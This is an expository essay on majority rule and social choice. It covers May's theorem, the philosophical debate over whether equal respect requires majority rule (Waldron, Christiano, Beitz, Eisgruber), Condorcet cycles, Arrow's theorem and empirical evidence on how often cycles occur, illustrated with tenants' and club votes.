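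Majority rule can meet May's conditions while ignoring strength of preference because his ballots let voters only choose an option or abstain. If members could instead write any whole number from −10 to 10, and the sign of the total decided the result, the rule would be decisive, anonymous and neutral. It would also be positively responsive, because a voter who moved from 2 to 5 would break a tie. Majority rule, applied to the same ballots, would ignore that move and so violate the condition. The four conditions therefore single out majority rule only if the group has already decided not to ask voters how much they care.

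People can exaggerate, which is the strongest practical reason not to ask how strongly they feel. If everyone in the club is honest, the 55 write 1 and the 45 write −10, and quiet wins by 450 to 55. But members can write 10 however weakly they feel. If 44 of the 55 do so, the music wins by 451 to 450. If everyone exaggerates, the score is 550 to 450, and the rule gives the same result as majority rule. The rule does the most damage when only some people exaggerate, because it shifts influence from honest members to those who exaggerate.

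Even when members report their preferences honestly, the numbers are hard to compare, because one member's 10 may express a mild irritation and another's a hardship. Brandt doubts that people can put reliable numbers on their own preferences, even when they believe they can. Strong feelings are also a poor guide to what someone deserves, since a fanatic would outweigh several patient people with better reasons. Defenders of votes weighted by stakes avoid this last problem by measuring interests instead of feelings, but someone then has to assess each member's interests.

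Equal ballots can also be defended on grounds of equality. Sadurski's *Majority Rule, Legitimacy and Political Equality* (2005) treats the neglect of intensity as one of the puzzles that a defence of majority rule has to solve. He bases the legitimacy of majority rule on equal political opportunity, and argues that this is the right kind of equality when people disagree about which outcomes would treat everyone equally. On such a view, each person has an equal opportunity to affect the decision, and nobody has to prove how much it matters to her. This is a good reason to keep equal ballots, but it does little to help the 45 who can no longer use the reading room.

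Exaggeration is less of a problem if it reduces a member's say in other decisions. Suppose each member gets ten votes to spread over ten decisions. A member who puts all ten on the reading room has none left for anything else, so her ballot is some evidence of what she cares about most. But members can also gain by guessing how others will vote. If a permanent majority of 60 spreads its votes evenly, it casts 60 on each decision. The other 40 members have 400 votes between them and could win six of the ten decisions by putting at least 61 on each. The majority would then start to concentrate its votes too, and the results would depend partly on which side predicted the other better.

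The budget also works only if there is a series of decisions and people care most about different ones. When there is only one decision, discussion can still show how strongly people feel, which the ballots don't record. Only six of the 55 have to change their minds to keep the room quiet, and someone with only a mild preference for music may well do so after hearing from a member who would have to stop coming if it were played.

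## From the four conditions to treating voters as equals

The 45 members who can no longer use the reading room might ask why they should be bound by a decision just because more members voted for it. A common answer is that majority rule treats the 45 and the 55 as equals, and several philosophers cite May's theorem in support. The full argument is as follows.

1. People who disagree about a decision that will bind them all have equal claims to a say in it.
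2. A decision rule honours equal claims only if it is decisive, anonymous, neutral and positively responsive.
3. Between two options, only simple majority rule meets those four conditions.
4. So, between two options, only simple majority rule treats people as equals.

May proved the third statement. The first two are moral claims, which no theorem could establish. The argument also starts from people's claim to a say but ends with treating them as equals, which may require more. Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that all other rules fail to treat people as equals. Majority rule could meet the four conditions and still fail to do so in some other way.

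### What to tell someone who has lost

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses an argument of this kind against letting courts strike down laws that elected legislatures pass. His *Law and Disagreement* (1999) stresses that people who care about rights still disagree about what those rights are. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he imagines a citizen who has lost a vote on such a question. She may never come to agree with the result, even if she is neither obtuse nor unreasonable. So she asks about the procedure, wanting to know why these people got to decide and why those who agreed with her did not get more weight.

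Waldron tells a citizen who objects to a legislature's decision that she counted as much as anyone else in the elections that chose its members. He appeals to majority rule to explain why the legislators on her side got no extra weight. He writes that majority rule does better than any other rule at being neutral between the contested outcomes, treating participants equally, and giving each opinion "the greatest weight possible compatible with giving equal weight to all opinions". He treats this defence as well known and cites May and Amartya Sen for the theorem behind it. But he then recommends majority rule "or something like it", which is a weaker claim than saying that no other rule will do.

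Waldron also limits the first premise. He thinks majority rule is appropriate only for people who have a moral claim to count as equals in the decision. Citizens have this claim, and legislators have it indirectly, because giving them equal votes is a rough way of respecting the people they represent. The nine members of the US Supreme Court also decide cases by five votes to four, but they take part because of their job and represent nobody. In a later article on majority voting in courts, Waldron (2014) looks for a reason to count judges equally. The best he can find is that discounting one judge's vote would slight the voters who elected the president who appointed her, which he admits is very indirect.

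Another limit came out of a conversation with Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who defended judicial review. If someone has to leave an overcrowded lifeboat, the passengers should not choose that person by majority vote. Waldron accepts this, though he thinks they could fairly vote on a general rule, such as whether to draw straws or to send the oldest. The same worry arises if eight of the nine tenants vote that Ana should pay for the whole roof. The vote meets all of May's conditions and gives Ana the same say as everyone else, but her neighbours have still exploited her.

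Robert Dahl goes further than Waldron by making political equality part of the definition of democracy. In an earlier book with Charles Lindblom, he claimed that if a minority prevails over a majority, the minority's votes must have counted for more. That would make majority rule follow almost directly from equality. Yet in *Democracy and Its Critics*, Dahl gave May's theorem as one of four justifications for majority rule, then concluded that no single decision rule suits every democratic decision.

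### Whether neutrality is about people

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues for the second premise in detail in *Political Equality* (1990). He holds that when people decide together about things that affect nearly all of them, each should have an equal share of the means of getting what they want, most obviously votes. He borrows an example from Brian Barry in which five passengers in a train compartment vote on whether to allow smoking. Some get what they want and others don't, so the equality must lie in the rule rather than the outcome. Christiano identifies anonymity and neutrality as the two features that make the rule equal.

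Anonymity stops the rule from giving one person's vote more weight than another's. Neutrality is harder to connect to the equal treatment of voters because it mentions only options. Christiano considers the objection that a bias towards the status quo disadvantages nobody in particular, because everyone faces the same obstacle to change and some people just happen to like things as they are. He replies that people take part in decisions as initiators as well as voters. Under a supermajority rule, someone who wants to bring about change has a harder task than someone who wants to prevent it, even though swapping their ballots would not change the result.

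This reply works well for the roof and the boiler. Both are new proposals, and if the rules favour boilers, whoever proposes a boiler has an easier task than whoever proposes a roof. The reply works less well for a club that requires 60 votes for any change, if the members who propose changes this year oppose them next year. Their prospects are then roughly equal over several years, so Christiano needs a reason to require equality in every vote.

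In *Social Justice in the Liberal State*, Bruce Ackerman connects both conditions to a rule that nobody may justify having power by saying that their idea of a good life is better than other people's, or that they are superior to other people. This rule makes it hard to defend favouring one option because it is the better way to live, or giving some people extra votes because they are superior. But it doesn't forbid every departure from May's conditions. For example, a club can favour the status quo because change is hard to reverse, without praising anyone's way of life.

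Waldron doubts that neutrality always holds in courts. At least five of the seven judges on Nebraska's supreme court must agree before it can strike down a law, and Waldron calls this presumption in favour of the law "by no means a silly position". He also points out that fairness depends partly on whom a group is trying to be fair to. A jury that must be unanimous is fair to the defendant, whereas a democratic vote is supposed to be fair to the voters. The second premise is only about fairness to voters, so it fits the tenants better than a jury.

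### How much weight each vote can have

Waldron's phrase "the greatest weight possible" takes the place of positive responsiveness, but it is a stronger requirement. May required only that one extra vote break a tie. In his 2014 article, Waldron says that majority rule gives each vote as much weight as possible in the direction it points. This requirement excludes the odd-number rule, under which a tenant can always reverse the result but may defeat the roof by voting for it. Saunders offers lottery voting as another way to treat voters equally, and Waldron replies that majority rule gives each vote more weight than lottery voting does.

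Whether he is right depends on how we measure weight. Suppose all nine tenants vote, and Ana votes for the roof instead of the boiler. The table shows by how many percentage points this raises the roof's chance of winning.

| Rule | The other eight toss coins | Five of the others want the boiler and three want the roof |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority rule | 27 | 0 |
| Seven votes to win, otherwise a coin toss | 11 | 0 |
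| Lottery voting | 11 | 11 |

Majority rule gives Ana's vote more than twice as much weight as lottery voting does if nobody can predict how the others will vote, but no weight if the same five people always vote together against her. Waldron's reply therefore holds on average but not for a member of a permanent minority.

Decisiveness has less to do with respect. One reason for it is practical, since a group needs a result. When Waldron asks why courts use majority rule, colleagues often tell him that it is efficient. He replies that tossing a coin as soon as a case arrived would be even more efficient. They then object that a coin toss would be unfair or would ignore the arguments, so efficiency was not their only reason.

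### Whether an equal say is enough

In *Political Equality* (1989), Charles Beitz rejects the inference from equal respect to majority rule. He objects that it relies on an "implausibly narrow understanding" of equal respect, one that leaves out the content of political decisions. On his view, the vote that makes Ana pay for the whole roof fails to respect her equally, whatever procedure is used.

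In *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron replies that even if most people agree with Beitz in the abstract, they disagree about which outcomes are respectful. Some of Ana's neighbours may think she should pay because she is rich, and others may think that outrageous. Writing one of these views into the group's procedure would favour it over the others before anyone voted. He concludes that a divided society can use only the narrow understanding. He suspects that majority rule is the only procedure that fits it, but doubts that anyone can prove this. May proved that only majority rule meets the four conditions, but no one has proved that even this narrow kind of equal respect requires all four.

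According to the resulting position, as Estlund describes it in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, a society can justify fair majority procedures to its members, but anything more substantive fails to respect their disagreements.

Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, calls this reasoning a non sequitur. He agrees that every account of fair procedure is controversial, but argues that majority rule is controversial too. It expresses one of several accounts of equal respect, and an unpopular one, since nearly everyone wants something more. He adds that people who value majority rule often value it together with protections for individual rights, so taking only the part they share and calling it neutral misrepresents what they agreed on.

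Eisgruber is right that a narrow idea can be as partisan as a broad one. Waldron still has a practical point. A group can count votes without first agreeing on which outcomes are respectful, but it can't apply Beitz's standard until it agrees on at least some of them. The group could also consult a judge or toss a coin without that agreement, though, so disagreement about outcomes doesn't single out majority rule. Waldron rules out the judge because ordinary people would have no equal say, and the coin because it ignores their votes. Neither objection applies to lottery voting, which gives everyone an equal say and depends on the votes.

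Saunders explains why the step to majority rule seems more obvious than it is. People tend to conflate majority rule and political equality with democracy, which he defines as a group's decisions responding appropriately to its members' expressed wishes. Votes weighted by stakes can be democratic without political equality. A coin toss gives members equal influence, because none of them has any, but it isn't democratic. Lottery voting is both democratic and politically equal, but it isn't majority rule. It is also a counterexample to Dahl and Lindblom's claim, since a minority can win even though every ballot has equal weight.

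Saunders lists Mathias Risse's *Arguing for Majority Rule* (2004) among the few works that had already questioned the central place of majority rule. Risse thinks the standard arguments for it have systematic gaps. The argument from equal respect has a gap when it compares majority rule only with worse alternatives, such as rule by a minority or extra votes for the rich. It is easy to show that majority rule is better than these, but that leaves open whether some other equal procedure would do as well.

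A defender of majority rule may be able to give losing voters a reason to obey a law without proving that majority rule is the only rule that treats voters as equals. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, argues that a citizen should obey a law because everyone had an equal say in making it, and by disobeying she would fail to respect other people's equality. If that argument is sound, it should also apply to any other procedure that gives people an equal say, such as lottery voting.

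The dispute also depends on what political equality is for. Niko Kolodny values democracy because it helps people live together without anyone standing above or below anyone else. On this view, nobody should have a greater opportunity than others to influence decisions that bind them all. This standard compares people's opportunities, so it doesn't require a group to give each vote the greatest possible effect, and it allows the district systems that Kolodny accepts. For Wodak, equality concerns what voters can actually achieve, given how others vote, which brings his view closer to positive responsiveness.

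### Equality in each vote and equality over many

Christiano sees a further gap between fair voting and political equality. May's conditions apply to one decision at a time, but people care about how their lives go as a whole.

| | Paint the stairs | Plant a tree | Buy a bicycle rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | no | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Carla | yes | no | no |
| Dan | yes | yes | yes |
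| Eve | yes | yes | yes |
| Result | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 |

Each vote meets all four conditions. But Ana, Ben and Carla, who are a majority, each lose two of the three votes, while Dan and Eve win every time.

Christiano notes that separate votes also leave out how the issues are connected. A passenger may not mind smoke if the radio is playing, but can't express this in separate votes on smoking and the radio. He argues that giving people equal control over their whole lives would require a single vote on every issue that will ever arise, which is impossible because nobody knows what issues will arise or what people will want by then. He concludes that a voting procedure alone cannot provide an adequate account of political equality. The second premise may therefore identify fair conditions for one vote without describing what a fair political system needs.

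### Voting on rights

Besides disagreeing about what to do, the tenants may disagree about whether a vote is an acceptable way to settle the question. Suppose someone proposes that the association's officers may enter flats without notice. Ben thinks his neighbours should not get to vote on his privacy, while Carla thinks the members should decide.

A majority vote is neutral, in May's sense, between allowing entry and forbidding it, but not between Ben and Carla, because holding the vote accepts Carla's view that the members should decide. Even if the proposal fails by seven to two, Ben keeps his privacy only because seven people voted against it, and they could change their minds next year. Giving the question to a judge would not be neutral either, because it would accept Ben's view that the members should not decide.

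Waldron accepts that majority rule leaves rights "up for grabs" whenever people disagree about them in good faith. He argues that a community that says a right is beyond voting has already taken a side, and one may ask how it did so without some earlier decision. He doesn't object to slowing such votes down, for example by making it hard to reopen a question for a time, but he opposes taking the question away from the voters.

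Dworkin argues that a majority has no authority over people unless its members already treat them with equal concern and respect. If a group of terrorists lets a hostage vote on his own fate and then outvotes him, the vote gives them no right to kill him. Dworkin infers that a court does no harm to democracy when it correctly strikes down a law for violating a right on which democracy depends.

In reply, Waldron imagines the Queen ending a long argument about Britain's electoral system by imposing a new one. Even if her system is more democratic, she has settled the question undemocratically. New Zealand settled a similar question with two referendums. On equal concern, Waldron distinguishes getting other people's rights right from trying in good faith to do so. No society achieves the first, but it is reasonable to require the good-faith effort, and he thinks a society can meet that requirement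 while its members disagree.

Waldron also objects to calling every defeat on a question of rights a tyranny of the majority. He distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake in it. He thinks the cases to worry about are those where the two groups coincide, as when white legislators outvote black legislators to protect white privilege. But on abortion, many women and many men vote on each side. If Ben's six allies and two opponents are spread evenly among people the officers want to visit and people they would leave alone, a defeat for either side is not a sign of oppression.

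This defence depends on people voting according to what they think is right. Waldron assumes that most members of the society take rights seriously and that selfish interests do not usually drive their disagreements. Eisgruber doubts that elections encourage such behaviour. Voters cast secret ballots, give no reasons and know that one vote almost never decides an election, so they have little incentive to study the issues. Nothing stops them from voting for whatever makes them better off, and most people consider that acceptable. Yet if the same people served on a jury, nobody would ask them to decide the case according to their own financial interests. A group can reduce the problem by making members give reasons before they vote, which is easier in a committee than in a country.

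### Choosing a voting rule by vote

If a group votes on which voting rule to use, it needs a rule for that vote, and a rule for choosing that one, and so on. It can't end this regress by picking whichever rule gives the best results, because members disagree about which results are best. Waldron gives the example of a libertarian and a social democrat, who would each design a constitution to produce the laws they want.

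Sometimes the question is also who may vote. Waldron accepts that a majority of men has no moral right to decide for everyone whether women may vote, but it doesn't follow that a king or a court has that right. He says such a society is in a "legitimacy-free zone", where people can only hope that a legitimate system somehow emerges. A vote by men to admit women would have the same defect as a vote to exclude them, although women would have good reason to accept the victory.

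The case is different if everyone already has the right in question. Suppose all the tenants may vote, and they decide by majority to take the vote away from anyone who owes rent. All the tenants could take part in that decision, so even its opponents can't object that some were excluded from it. That objection does apply to every later vote, including one to restore the right.

Eisgruber takes Waldron to mean that once neutrality proves impossible, a society need not consider democratic legitimacy when it chooses a procedure. In the chapter itself, the legitimacy-free zone covers only cases in which people lack a right that some of them think any legitimate vote would require. Waldron still thinks ordinary democratic procedures are better than rule by judges. Eisgruber's stronger point is that one answer can be better than another even without a neutral starting point. People can still argue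 for a procedure on its merits, knowing that others will disagree.

Waldron says that, in practice, a group can use its existing rule to decide whether to keep that rule. The group needs some procedure and this is the one available, so using it doesn't give the rule special status. He is right that using a rule does not amount to endorsing it, but the choice of rule can still determine the result. The 55 club members who could not repeal the 60-vote rule could have kept simple majority rule if the club had started with it, so the same ballots preserve whichever rule came first.

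The regress is a problem only for someone who thinks that every rule must get its authority from an earlier vote. A group can begin with a rule that everyone accepts or has followed for years, or it can rely on an argument that the rule is fair, such as the argument from equal respect. The truth of that argument's moral premises doesn't depend on a vote, so if they are true, they support majority rule before anyone votes on it.

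### Separating the proof from the moral argument

May's conditions are value-neutral as definitions. A heating system could have nine identical sensors, each of which can report that the building is too cold, that it is too warm, or nothing at all. The system turns the heating up or down according to which report is more common, and leaves it alone if there is a tie. This is simple majority rule, and it meets all four conditions. But nobody thinks the sensors have equal claims to influence the heating. An engineer who finds that one of them is unreliable can give it less weight without wronging it.

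The four conditions become morally important when they apply to people, and insisting on them then requires a justification. Readers can easily slip from a mathematical result to a moral claim that resembles it, as in the following pairs.

| What the mathematics shows | What needs a moral argument |
|---|---|
| Only simple majority rule meets all four conditions. | Equal claims to a say require all four conditions. |
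| A rule that requires 60 votes out of 100 for change is not neutral. | A bias against change wrongs the people who want it. |
| Counting by floors breaks anonymity but gives every tenant an equivalent role. | Equality requires more than equivalent roles. |
| If the others vote at random, a vote has more effect under majority rule than under lottery voting. | Average effect matters more than giving a permanent minority some chance of winning. |

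By May's theorem, nobody can consistently accept all four conditions for a choice between two options and still prefer a rule other than majority rule. But a critic can escape this conclusion by rejecting just one condition. Someone who says that only majority rule treats people as equals therefore has to defend all four, and also explain why equality forbids a group from deciding by drawing one ballot at random.

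## Why the theorem does not extend to three options

May's theorem covers two options, but the tenants' original list might have had three: a roof, a boiler and a lift. May thought longer lists raised no new problem. He remarked that if a group knows which of any two options it prefers, it can use those preferences to choose from the whole list, so the problem "reduces to the case of two alternatives".

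Kenneth Arrow replied in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* that using votes on pairs to choose among three options works only if the group's preferences are *transitive*. This means that if the group prefers the roof to the boiler and the boiler to the lift, it also prefers the roof to the lift. Without transitivity, the votes on pairs may not determine a single choice from all three.

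Arrow added that many rules satisfy May's conditions once there are more than two options. One is *plurality rule*, under which each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Another is the *Borda count*, which gives options points for their place on each ballot and picks the one with the highest total. Suppose five of nine tenants rank the roof first, the boiler second and the lift last, while the other four rank the boiler first, the lift second and the roof last. Under plurality rule, the roof wins by five votes to four. If the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, the boiler wins with 13 points to the roof's 10 and the lift's 4.

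Both rules treat voters alike and options alike, and under both, an extra vote or point breaks a tie. A tenant who accepts all four conditions must therefore choose between the two rules on other grounds. Arrow doubted that it would be easy to describe every rule that meets May's conditions for three or more options, though later theorems single out particular rules by adding conditions or limiting what voters can write on their ballots.

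### A cycle with three voters

Suppose Ana ranks the roof first, the boiler second and the lift third. Ben ranks the boiler first, the lift second and the roof third. Carla ranks the lift first, the roof second and the boiler third.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | roof | boiler | lift |
| Ben | boiler | lift | roof |
| Carla | lift | roof | boiler |

Ana and Carla prefer the roof to the boiler, Ana and Ben prefer the boiler to the lift, and Ben and Carla prefer the lift to the roof. This is a *majority cycle*, which Condorcet described in 1785. Each tenant's ranking is consistent, but the majorities contradict each other because each is a different pair of people. No option beats every other option in a two-way majority vote, so there is no *Condorcet winner*.

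The majorities in a cycle can be much larger than two to one. If nine tenants rank nine options arranged in a circle, each starting one place further round than the previous tenant, every option loses to the one before it by eight votes to one. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) points out that the share of voters who prefer a particular alternative to the winner can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

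Committees often choose among three options by voting between two of them, then between the winner and the third. With the ballots of Ana, Ben and Carla, the order in which the options are voted on determines which one wins.

| First vote | Winner | Option introduced last | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof against boiler | roof | lift | lift |
| Boiler against lift | boiler | roof | roof |
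| Lift against roof | lift | boiler | boiler |

The option introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. This happens even though each vote is a simple majority vote that meets all of May's conditions.

Tenants who foresee this can vote against their real preferences. If the lift is introduced last, Ana knows that it would beat the roof, and it is her least favourite option. She does better to vote for the boiler in the first round, because the boiler then wins both votes. If everyone looks ahead, the option introduced last always loses, but the order still determines the winner. Grofman studies both tactics in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, along with adding or removing options.

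### Why the result must be a tie

No other rule can pick a single winner from these three ballots without breaking anonymity or neutrality. Suppose a rule names the roof as the only winner. On every ballot, replace "roof" with "boiler", "boiler" with "lift" and "lift" with "roof". By neutrality, the boiler must now win. But Ana now has Ben's old ballot, Ben has Carla's and Carla has Ana's. They have only exchanged ballots, so by anonymity the roof must still win.

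The same contradiction arises if the rule names either of the other options or declares a tie between any two options, so the result must be a three-way tie. A rule that satisfies both conditions therefore cannot always name one winner, even when everyone votes and nobody is indifferent. The nine tenants would face the same tie if three of them submitted each ranking.

Not every cycle forces a tie. If two tenants vote like Ana, two like Ben and one like Carla, the roof beats the boiler by three to two, the boiler beats the lift by four to one, and the lift beats the roof by three to two. Because the majorities differ in size, a rule can use the margins to pick a winner and still treat all voters equally and all options equally. But any rule that picks a winner here has to overrule a majority, and May's conditions for two options don't determine which majority to overrule.

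### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem shows that the difficulty extends beyond majority rule. No procedure that turns voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all five of the following conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Does majority voting on each pair meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure accepts every possible profile. | yes |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group. | yes |
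| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two. | yes |
| No dictator | No single person's preferences always prevail. | yes |
| Transitivity | The group's preferences form a consistent ranking. | no |

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) likewise identifies transitivity as the only condition that majority voting on pairs fails. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes the failure as a violation of unrestricted domain. The two descriptions differ only in whether a cycle counts as an outcome. When the votes produce a cycle, majority voting has an intransitive outcome if cycles count, and no outcome if only rankings do.

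One proof of Arrow's theorem uses the same three ballots. By unanimity, all the voters together are a winning coalition. If the smallest winning coalition has at least two members, we can divide it into two parts. Everyone in one part votes like Ana, everyone in the other like Carla, and everyone else like Ben.

The whole coalition prefers the roof to the boiler, so the group must too. If the group also prefers the roof to the lift, the people voting like Ana have decided that pair against everyone else. If it doesn't, the lift ranks at least as high as the roof and so, by transitivity, above the boiler, which means the people voting like Carla have decided that pair against everyone else. In either case, part of the coalition has decided one pair alone. Independence and unanimity extend its power to every pair, so it is a winning coalition too, contradicting the assumption that the original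 was the smallest. The smallest winning coalition must therefore have one member, who is a dictator.

Since anonymity excludes a dictator, Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that no rule that respects unanimity can be anonymous, neutral and transitive for all profiles. But their version of neutrality includes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which May's does not. The Borda count fails independence but meets the other requirements. In the earlier example, the boiler won by 13 points to 10. If the boiler's four supporters had ranked the roof second and the lift last, the roof would have won by 14 to 13, even though no voter had changed their ranking of the roof against the boiler.

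A group may dislike that result, but it is hard to see how it treats any voter as less than an equal. Arrow's theorem shows that a group with three options must give up at least one of Arrow's conditions. Some of those conditions have little to do with equality, so the theorem doesn't show that the group must treat its members unequally.

### How far a series of votes can lead

A series of majority votes can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose a second builder offers the same roof at a higher price, and all three tenants rank the more expensive roof just below the cheaper one. They first plan to buy the cheaper roof. Ben and Carla vote to replace it with the lift, Ana and Ben vote to replace the lift with the boiler, and Ana and Carla vote to replace the boiler with the more expensive roof. The tenants end up paying more for the same roof.

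The political scientists Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that such paths are common when options vary in more than one way. Suppose the three tenants are deciding how much to spend on the garden and how much on the stairs. Each budget is a point on a graph, and each tenant prefers budgets closer to her favourite. Two tenants can agree on an improvement unless the current budget lies on the straight line between their favourites. If the three favourites form a triangle, no point lies on all three sides, so some pair of tenants always prefers another budget to the current one.

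McKelvey proved that in such cases a series of majority votes can lead from any budget to any other. The main exceptions are symmetrical. For example, if the three favourites lie on one line, the middle one beats every other budget. With more voters and more than one issue, a Condorcet winner requires a balance of opinion. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) describes that balance as highly unlikely in a large national election.

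The theorem proves only that a path exists. For a group to follow it, someone has to work out the right motions, put them in the right order and stop the voting at the right moment. The other members have to vote for each small gain without looking ahead. A rule against reopening decisions would make this much harder.

### Who reduced the list to two

William Riker, a critic of populist democracy, objected that in most votes between two options, someone has already selected which two to offer. If that selection was unfair, counting the votes fairly does not correct it.

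This can happen without a cycle. Suppose the nine tenants have the following preferences.

| Number of tenants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | roof | lift | boiler |
| 3 | boiler | lift | roof |
| 2 | lift | boiler | roof |

The treasurer drops the lift because only two of the nine tenants put it first. The boiler then beats the roof by five to four. This vote meets all of May's conditions, but the lift would have beaten the boiler by six to three and the roof by five to four.

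A common reply to Riker is that cycles are rare. If there is a Condorcet winner on the list and people vote sincerely, it wins no matter when it enters the voting, so the order doesn't matter. This largely answers the worry about order, which Goodin and List also attribute to Riker. It doesn't answer the worry about selection, because the tenants never got to vote on the lift, even though it was a Condorcet winner.

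### How often cycles occur

Twelve of the 216 possible profiles for Ana, Ben and Carla contain a cycle, so if each chose a ranking at random, the chance of a cycle would be 5.6 per cent. For a very large group with three options, the chance is about 8.8 per cent, and it rises with the number of options.

Real elections produce far fewer cycles. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in nearly 2,000 ranked-ballot elections and in online polls. Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in surveys of 424,413 people from 59 countries.

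| Source | Votes or surveys | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US elections (Todd and Volić) | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections (Todd and Volić) | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian elections (Todd and Volić) | 328 | 0 |
| National election surveys (Barbaro and Kurella) | 253 | 1 |
| Online polls (Todd and Volić) | 22,309 | about 5,900 |

The two American cases were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes the Oakland race as the first documented case in which voters could rank all the candidates.

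Barbaro and Kurella converted survey ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale into rankings. The one cycle they found, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups. They also redrew each sample 10,000 times to see whether chance had hidden any cycles, and in 232 of the 253 elections none of the redrawn samples contained one. Earlier researchers had found two likely cycles, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

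Close majorities are not enough to produce a cycle. Among 938 Dutch respondents in 2017, the centre-left party D66 led the conservative VVD by 15, the VVD led the Greens by 8, and D66 narrowly led the Greens. Reversing the first two results would have created a cycle, but only the 50 respondents who ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 third favoured both reversals. A cycle would also have appeared if the Greens had overtaken D66 while the other two results stayed the same. The finding that there was a Condorcet winner still held when the researchers redrew the sample.

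Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles to how voters think about politics. People tend to prefer parties close to their own position, so they seldom rank the party in the middle last. If nobody ranks the boiler last, for example, anyone who prefers the roof to the boiler must rank the lift last. A majority that prefers the roof to the boiler therefore also prefers the roof to the lift, so there can be no cycle. Real voters follow this pattern only roughly, but that is usually enough to prevent a cycle.

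This evidence is less reassuring for a small group like the tenants. About 26 per cent of the online polls had no Condorcet winner, and those with one averaged only 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the polls without a winner must have had ties, which are more common in small groups. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a collection that also includes sports results. There was a Condorcet winner in 86 per cent of cases, and in another 8 per cent an option tied with at least one rival but lost to none. In the remaining 6 per cent every option lost to some other, so there was a cycle. Among rankings of cities, the share with a cycle was 35 per cent.

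Election results are also weak evidence about votes on policies, because parties and candidates offer voters only a few packages. Cycles are unavoidable when a group divides money by majority vote. If Ana, Ben and Carla share £90 equally, any two of them can vote to take the third's £30 and split it. Whatever the division, somebody has money that the other two can take. The political scientist Nicholas Miller thought this kind of instability could protect minorities, because a majority that can always break up has a reason not to treat its opponents too badly.

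These counts also cannot test Riker's claim about selection. Ballots and surveys include only the options that somebody put on them, so the data cannot show support for a popular option that was left off.

### Finding a hidden third option

A yes-or-no vote is a choice between two options only if "no" means the same thing to everyone. Suppose nine tenants vote on a motion to buy a boiler. Four want the boiler most, three want the roof most and two want the lift most, but the other five all rank the boiler second. If those five vote no, three hoping to get the roof and two hoping to get the lift, the motion fails by five to four. Yet the boiler would beat the roof by six to three and the lift by seven to two.

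The simplest test for hidden options is to ask several opponents, separately, what they expect to happen if the motion fails. If their answers differ, there is at least one more option than the two being voted on. It also helps to ask supporters what they expect if the motion passes, since club members who vote to "replace the cleaning company" may each have a different replacement in mind.

A motion that joins two decisions also leaves out options. "Buy a boiler and raise the service charge" omits buying the boiler from savings, which might be more popular than accepting or rejecting the whole motion. Other warning signs that there are more than two options are a shortlist that one person drew up, an amendment that the chair refused to put to the vote, or a planned series of votes in which each winner faces a new rival.

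Sometimes there are only two options, as when a grant will pay only for a roof or a boiler. Otherwise, the tenants can replace "no" with the alternatives people have in mind. Three options make three pairs, so the tenants can use three shows of hands to find out whether one option beats both of the others. If none does, there is a cycle or a tie, and the tenants need another rule to choose a winner.

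## Choosing a rule for three or more options

Even when there is no cycle, reasonable rules can pick different winners. Suppose the 100 members of a club are choosing between three sites for a new clubhouse, A, B and C, and rank them as follows.

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | A | B | C |
| 16 | A | C | B |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 23 | C | B | A |

B beats A by 53 votes to 47 and C by 51 to 49, so B is the Condorcet winner. But plurality rule picks A, which has 37 first places to C's 33 and B's 30. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so it picks C, with 112 points to B's 104 and A's 84.

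All three methods treat the members alike, so members who dislike the result can't complain that the rule favoured others. The methods also treat the sites alike, and with only two sites they would all agree with simple majority rule. The theorems that extend May's lead to different rules, and most of the conditions they add have little to do with equality between voters.

### One name on each ballot

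In many elections, including those for the British and Canadian parliaments, voters can name only one option. If the club votes this way, the tellers see only three totals, 37, 30 and 33, so they can't know that B would beat either rival one-on-one. Goodin and List prove that for ballots like these, plurality rule is the only rule that accepts every profile and is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. Two years earlier, Mathias Risse had doubted that any extension of May's theorem would keep its simple assumptions.

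The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the vote totals matter. Suppose a rule lets B win or tie with 30 votes when A has 37. If A and B swap places on every ballot, A has 30 votes and B has 37, and by neutrality A must now win or tie. But the same totals would arise if seven of A's supporters switched to B. Since B was already winning or tied, positive responsiveness would then make B the sole winner, so A could not win or tie. The same contradiction arises for any winning or tied option with fewer votes than another, and by neutrality options that share the lead must tie.

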